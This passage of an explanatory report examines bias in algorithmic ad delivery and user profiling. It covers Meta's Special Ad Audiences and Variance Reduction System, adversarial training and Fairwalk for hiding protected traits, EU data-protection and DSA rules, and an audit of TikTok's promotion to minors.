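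The first major remedy was to remove some traits from the software's inputs. In 2019, Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, and replaced lookalike audiences for housing, job and credit ads with Special Ad Audiences. These also found people similar to those on an advertiser's list, but the software could not use age, gender, postcode, relationship status, religious or political views, school, or the "interested in" field.

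*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* compared ordinary lookalike audiences with Special Ad Audiences. The researchers made lists of 10,000 New York voters with different shares of men, used both tools to build audiences from each list, and ran the same ad for Google's search engine to both audiences. When the list contained only women, 96.1% of the people reached through the lookalike audience were women, compared with 91.2% through the Special Ad Audience. When it contained only men, the shares of men were over 99% and over 95%. Age followed the same pattern, as lists of people aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of about 22 with either tool.

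To estimate each audience's racial makeup, the researchers used Facebook's audience-size estimates to work out how many people in it were on each of two large lists of North Carolina voters, one of Black voters and one of white voters.

| Built from 10,000 | Tool | Share of the Black list included | Share of the white list included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61% | 16% |
| Black voters | Special Ad Audience | 62% | 12% |
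| White voters | Lookalike | 17% | 42% |
| White voters | Special Ad Audience | 10% | 36% |

On these figures, the new tool was no improvement. When the audiences were built from lists of Black voters, a Black voter was 3.8 times as likely as a white voter to be in the lookalike audience and 5.1 times as likely to be in the Special Ad Audience. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 lists of each kind, the new tool's audiences were slightly less skewed. The researchers treat the racial results as only suggestive because most people in these audiences were not on the voter lists.

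The researchers also simulated an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, using a list of Facebook's own employees. When they ran a job ad to the resulting Special Ad Audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random users. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the people reached, compared with 15% for the audience built from random users.

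The researchers don't accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. Other records can reveal a trait that the software never received, as with the vectors described earlier, so deleting a few fields does little to hide it. The auction can also skew who sees an ad, even when the audience is balanced. When ads ran to the Special Ad Audience built from random users, 66% of the people who saw one for jobs in artificial intelligence were men, and 72% of those who saw one for supermarket jobs were women.

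### The 2022 settlement

The next remedy acted on the ad auction itself. In June 2022, the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case within days. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, to pay the maximum penalty of $115,054, and to build a system called the Variance Reduction System. In the agreement (Justice Department, 2022), Meta denies liability and any wrongdoing.

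The system compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it.

1. It takes the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and calculates each group's share of all the ads they saw in the past 30 days. This is the target.
2. Once the ad is running, it calculates each group's share of that ad's views.
3. It computes the gap, which the settlement calls variance:

variance = ½ × Σ |target share − actual share|

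4. It raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to shrink the gap.

If women are 50% of the target but get only 33% of the lumber ad's views, the variance is ½ × (0.17 + 0.17) = 0.17, so 17% of the views would have to move from men to women. Raising the bid for women by half would make the ad worth 1.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.04 in their auctions, the same as for men. Cutting the bid for men by a third would also close the gap, by lowering the ad's value for them to 0.03, but then fewer men would see the ad and no more women would, which is called levelling down.

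The part of the system that adjusts bids receives the latest variance and a vector that summarises the user, but not the user's gender or race. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it had used those traits directly.

Meta needs to know people's gender and race to measure the gap, so it uses the gender they state and estimates their race from surname and postcode. As with the name-based guesses described earlier, errors in those estimates can hide a gap. If Meta misclassifies 20% of each of two racial groups as the other, it measures a true variance of 15% as 9%, which is under the 10% limit for most ads.

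### What the compliance reports could show

In January 2023, the Justice Department and Meta agreed on how many ads must stay under each limit.

| Variance | Ads with at least 300 views | Ads with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

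The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the government accepted, checks the results. It issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. According to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Guidehouse verified in the first report that the system had met the agreed standards. Guidehouse writes that it assessed how Meta sampled users, estimated race, added up ad views and computed the variance. But Imana and colleagues point out that Meta pays the firm and supplies the data, and that the firm runs no test ads and receives no information on costs.

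They also found gaps in the targets. The variance counts views, not people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would have a variance of zero. The targets also count each ad equally, however many views it gets. In a sample of almost 33,000 US political ads, the 19% with the most views received 79% of all views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, though the researchers present no evidence that it does so.

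### An outside test of the system

Imana and colleagues also ran 36 pairs of ads. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. The ads were really for things like hair products, golf and colleges, because Facebook might have rejected unlabelled housing ads. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget.

Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs. The researchers couldn't see Meta's target, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to be close to the estimate on average. The test shows that the system made the audiences of different ads much more alike, but not that the target is right.

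With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost advertisers 12% more. The hair-product ad, which Facebook steered toward Black women when the system was off, showed "levelling down" in four of six comparisons, meaning that both groups saw less of it.

This loss can be avoided. When the researchers instead divided the $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, the ads usually reached more people in every group than with Meta's system. But this method explicitly uses race and gender, and Meta no longer lets housing advertisers target by such traits, so Meta would have to run it for them.

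### After the settlement's term

The Justice Department announced in 2023 that its settlement with Meta would be subject to court oversight and regular review until 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended that term, the settlement no longer requires Meta to let anyone check its results.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, and the results suggest what can happen without binding targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of the people who saw it were Black. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% with no label. This comparison used only one ad and three audiences, but the variance stayed above 10% every time.

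Two European equality bodies have examined how Meta shows job ads, though neither can fine the company. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. In October 2025, France's Défenseur des droits found that Facebook's delivery of job ads amounted to indirect sex discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a disadvantage. Such a finding doesn't require proof that anyone meant to exclude women.

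The US housing settlement doesn't cover education. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging racial discrimination in access to higher education (*ERC v. Meta Complaint*). According to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, the group claims that Meta disproportionately steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. The alleged harm therefore includes the ads people see as well as those they miss.

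In July 2025 the D.C. Superior Court refused Meta's request to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, reports that the court called the alleged conduct "archetypal" discrimination. At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would break the law, so the ruling doesn't establish that Meta steers ads this way. Brody sees the case as a model for using state consumer protection law against biased algorithms while the federal government retreats from civil rights enforcement.

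## Correcting profiles and the limits of correction

Meta's Variance Reduction System adjusts who sees an ad but leaves the profiles unchanged. Researchers have tried to correct the profiles themselves by training user vectors that don't reveal a trait such as gender or race.

### Hiding a trait from a second model

The usual method is adversarial training. It adds a second model, the adversary, which tries to predict the protected trait from the vector.

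total loss = prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss

The prediction loss measures how badly the system predicts clicks, or whatever else the vector is for, and the adversary's loss measures how badly the adversary guesses the trait. Training keeps improving the adversary while changing the vectors to minimize a total, which is the prediction loss minus λ times the adversary's loss. A larger λ gives more weight to hiding the trait. Suppose one set of vectors has a prediction loss of 0.40 and an adversary's loss of 0.20, and another has 0.45 and 0.65. At λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.380 and 0.385, so the first set has the lower total, although it reveals the trait. At λ = 1 the totals are 0.20 and −0.20, so the second set has the lower total.

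Vectors can still reveal a trait even when an adversary fails to predict it from them. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to predict a tweet's mood or whether it mentioned another user. In one test, the adversary predicted the author's race correctly 49% of the time, which is about chance. They then froze the vectors and trained a new classifier of the same design, which was right 56% of the time, and 60% of the time on tweets that the network had never seen. This is probably because the adversary had to learn from vectors that kept changing, whereas the new classifier learned from fixed ones.

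*Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to film and music recommenders. The table shows how often a new classifier recovered the trait in each study. Guessing would give 50% in every row.

| Task | Trait | Recovered before | Recovered after | Performance on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood of tweets | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
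| Mentions in tweets | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mentions in tweets | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Films | Gender | 70.7% | 57.2% | 0.621 → 0.593 |
| Music | Gender | 71.7% | 60.9% | 0.211 → 0.206 |

The last two rows measure performance by ranking quality. This fell by 4.5% for films, but an ordinary model trained to the last round scored 0.591, so hiding gender may by itself have barely reduced ranking quality.

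Adversarial training did less well in later tests. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, tried it on three recommenders and four data sets, and ranking quality fell by 15% on average. With one recommender on music data, a classifier's success at recovering users' gender rose from 72% to 98%. They call this kind of training unstable. Their own method, RAID, shifts the vectors of men and women toward a common distribution to stop a classifier from telling them apart. It lowered ranking quality by 6% and usually reduced the classifier's success to chance, though with another recommender on the same music data a classifier still reached 64%. On film ratings, one type of classifier was right only 41% of the time after RAID. That may be an accident of the test, but an attacker who noticed it could reverse every guess and be right 59% of the time.

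A defence can also work against one type of classifier and fail against another. *Making Users Indistinguishable* (2023) describes a method that led a neural network to assign every user the same gender, while XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, recovered gender as well as before. Removing one trait also does not remove the others. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) notes that vectors may also encode age or country, and extends adversarial training to gender and age together.

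If a vector contained no information about gender, any decision based only on the vector would select men and women at the same rate, but it could still be less accurate for one gender than the other. Ranking programs also combine the vector with other inputs, which can reintroduce information about gender.

### Fair random walks

*Fairwalk*, by Rahman, Surma and colleagues, modifies node2vec, the random-walk method described earlier. At each step, Fairwalk picks one of the groups among a person's friends, giving each group an equal chance, and then picks a random friend from that group. For Del, who has two minority friends out of ten, the chance of stepping to a minority friend rises from 20% to 50%. Minority members therefore appear in more of the walks, and the vectors reflect them more.

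Rahman and colleagues tested Fairwalk, a method for making friend recommendations fairer, on Instagram data from London and Los Angeles. In Los Angeles, it raised the average share of recommendations that went to users labelled Asian from about 6% to 10%. Whether this counts as a correction depends on the goal. Fairwalk aims for an equal share for each of three racial groups, or 33%, and the change moved towards that. But if recommendations should match the population, no change was needed, because these users made up 6% of the sample.

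Fairwalk also found fewer of the friendships that the researchers had hidden for testing. Some loss is unavoidable, because people tend to befriend others like themselves, and the method deliberately departs from that pattern. The race and gender labels came from software that analysed profile photos, so some were probably wrong.

In an independent test, *DeBayes* (2020) found that Fairwalk made gender easier to recover from vectors of film ratings. It had no significant effect on a network of co-authors, possibly because many of them had worked only with people from their own continent. If all of a person's contacts belong to one group, a Fairwalk step is the same as an ordinary one, so the method does least for the most isolated people. An adversarial method in the same tests hid authors' continents even from a flexible classifier but predicted links much worse.

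Later methods make different trade-offs. *CrossWalk* (2021) reduced disparities more than Fairwalk but was slightly less accurate, while *FairDrop* (2021) hid the trait better but lost more accuracy. In *k-hop Fairness*, Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026) argue that a method that only aims for more links between groups can meet its target without reaching a segregated cluster, because the easiest such links to predict are between people whose friends are already mixed. They propose measuring fairness separately at each distance in the network, such as two or three steps away.

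### When fairness doesn't bring privacy

*Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs* (Surma, Backes and Zhang, 2025) tested whether corrections meant to make a model fairer also protect privacy. The study used graph neural networks to predict the occupations of users in two samples of about 67,000 each from the Slovak social network Pokec. A model counted as fair if it treated people from two regions alike, and as private if a classifier couldn't recover users' gender from its vectors.

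Adversarial training and a version of Fairwalk's weighting both reduced the differences between regions with a reasonable loss of accuracy. But adversarial training had no significant overall effect on how easily a classifier recovered gender. Two other methods, which filter the vectors or project gender out of them, made gender harder to recover but significantly reduced accuracy. Across the tests, gender tended to be easier to recover from more accurate networks. This would be expected if men and women in the data hold different jobs, since the same information then predicts both occupation and gender.

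For one type of network, combining adversarial training with the weighting gave the best fairness and low leakage on the NBA data described earlier. The test included only about 78 players, so each player accounts for more than one percentage point of accuracy.

### The sensitive data that fairness needs

To measure a racial gap, a company must know or guess the race of some people, and how many depends on the task. Suppose an ad reaches 25% of one group and 20% of another. With 2,500 volunteers from each, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.3 percentage points, small enough to detect the gap if the volunteers resemble other users. Adversarial training needs race labels for the users it trains on, but not for people whose vectors the system computes later. Fairwalk sorts everyone's friends into groups, so it needs a label for everyone in the network.

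The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts such labels. It prohibits processing sensitive data, including data on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Age and gender aren't on the list, so a company can check for gender bias more easily than for racial bias. If it guesses people's race from names or photos to check for racial bias, it creates a new sensitive profile that is wrong for many of them.

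The EU has moved to relax this rule. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that a deal reached on 7 May 2026 to amend the AI Act would permit processing these special categories of data. The European Commission had proposed this to help companies detect and correct bias. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

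### What users can delete

Facebook and Google have ad-preference pages where people can remove assigned interests and limit personalised ads. Removing an interest doesn't necessarily change the user vector. If someone removes "toys" from the list but 40 toy videos remain in their viewing history, a model that uses the history computes the same vector as before.

Deleting the videos as well would change the next vector, but the person's other viewing may still resemble a parent's. *LEGO* (2025) explains that sensitive traits aren't explicit entries in the training data, so deleting inputs can't effectively remove them, even if the company retrains the model from scratch. Users also can't delete what their friends' records reveal about them. Appealing a predicted age can work better, because a verified age replaces the prediction.

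An auditor could test a button that deletes interests by using several pairs of accounts with identical histories. The auditor would delete an interest from one account in half of the pairs, then compare the two feeds within every pair over the following weeks. If the feeds differ no more in those pairs than in the untouched pairs, the deletion probably changed only the list of interests.

### Rights under the GDPR

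People in the EU can ask a company for a copy of their data, have false data corrected and, in many cases, have data deleted. They can also stop a company from profiling them for direct marketing. Under guidelines that European regulators issued in 2018, the rights to correction and deletion cover the profile as well as the data behind it. Correction works for a false label such as "parent" but less well for a predicted probability. A 65% probability of gym membership isn't wrong just because the person turns out not to be a member. Vectors are also hard to correct because they contain no readable statement that a person could point to as false.

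The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted sensitive data broadly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that publishing the name of someone's partner counts as processing sensitive data if the name indirectly reveals sexual orientation. In a 2023 case against Meta, it held that linking visits to certain websites or apps to a user's account can also count, whether or not the information revealed is correct. A company therefore can't defend an inference about someone's religion by showing that it was wrong. It is less clear how the rule applies to a vector from which the company could infer religion but never does.

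The GDPR also limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a loan qualifies, but choosing a shoe ad for them usually doesn't. In 2023 the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 it added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

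A second reform, also part of the Commission's Digital Omnibus package, would change some of these rights. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission wants to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with rules on when companies may make such decisions. It also wants to restrict abusive requests for data. Regulators replied that whether a request is abusive should depend on the person's intentions, not on whether it serves a purpose other than data protection. A rejected job applicant, for example, may want the data to prove discrimination.

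Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that this reform was still before the Council, which represents the member states. The latest compromise text deleted three of the four main GDPR changes. One of the deleted changes would have made whether data counts as personal depend on who holds it, so a company that received user vectors but couldn't identify the users might have fallen outside the GDPR.

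### Testing the ad rules on TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires online platforms to tell users, for each ad, who paid for it and the main criteria used to target it. Platforms may not use sensitive data to profile people for ads, and may not show any ads based on profiling to users whom they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, point out that these rules cover only promotion that someone pays the platform to show. If a brand pays an influencer instead, the influencer's video isn't an ad under the DSA.

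They tested the rule for minors on TikTok in December 2025.

1. They created pairs of automated accounts in Germany, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, with the same gender and a single shared interest.
2. For a day, the accounts searched for that interest and watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos.
3. For ten days, each pair used TikTok for an hour a day, engaging with matching videos and skipping the rest.
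4. An AI model sorted the 7,095 videos the accounts received into formal ads, other promotional videos (disclosed or not) and ordinary videos.

The last column shows how often accounts of the same age with other interests received promotional videos on the topic.

| Account | Formal ads on the interest | Other promotion on the interest | Same topic, other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 (92%) | 6% |
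| Beauty, 21 | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 (64%) | 4% |
| Fitness, 17 | none shown | 40 of 45 (89%) | 5% |
| Fitness, 20 | 58 of 301 (19%) | 214 of 233 (92%) | 25% |
| Gaming, 16 | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 (93%) | 0% |
| Gaming, 21 | 49 of 208 (24%) | 82 of 93 (88%) | 1% |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the DSA on formal ads, but the minors received only 28 of these ads, compared with 515 for the adults. That is too few to rule out profiling, and three of the gaming account's seven ads matched its interest.

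The other promotional videos matched the minors' interests about nine times out of ten, and most carried no label. Solarova and colleagues describe this profiling as five to eight times stronger than in adults' formal ads, but that compares two kinds of content, and adults' other promotional videos were also closely matched. The accounts engaged only with videos on one topic, so TikTok would be expected to recommend more of that topic, including promotion. The audit therefore doesn't show that TikTok picks out promotional videos for minors. Its results still demonstrate that a 16-year-old can receive a stream of personalised beauty promotion without any breach of the DSA's ban.

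EU consumer law prohibits hidden advertising but doesn't specifically require platforms to find it. Solarova and colleagues want the law to define advertising by its commercial purpose, make platforms detect missing labels and extend the ban on profiling to this content. Their model classified about 90% of 113 checked videos correctly, so detection is feasible, but mistakes would be common. If a fifth of videos are promotional and a classifier correctly identifies 90% of both promotional and non-promotional videos, nearly a third of the videos it flags won't be promotional.

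### More data, fairer use or less profiling

More accurate profiles help most when a missing or false record would stop someone from getting a loan or passing an identity check. The person can supply the extra data, as when a tenant chooses to share records of rent payments. Collecting more behavioural data from everyone is harder to justify, because more detailed vectors can also reveal traits that people wanted to keep private.

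For job and housing ads, correcting delivery looks more reliable than trying to hide gender or race in the vector. Dividing the budget between groups, as Imana and colleagues did, directly controls who sees the ad, and an auditor can check the result. But this method requires the platform to use gender or race openly, which many people may find uncomfortable even when the purpose is to include them.

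Profiling less avoids most of these problems, and for cheap banner ads aimed at a common group it may cost advertisers little or nothing. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. But if that feed just shows what is popular, it will serve minorities badly, like the recommender that gave everyone the majority's favourite film. A feed based on topics that users choose would serve them better, and people could read and change everything it used about them.
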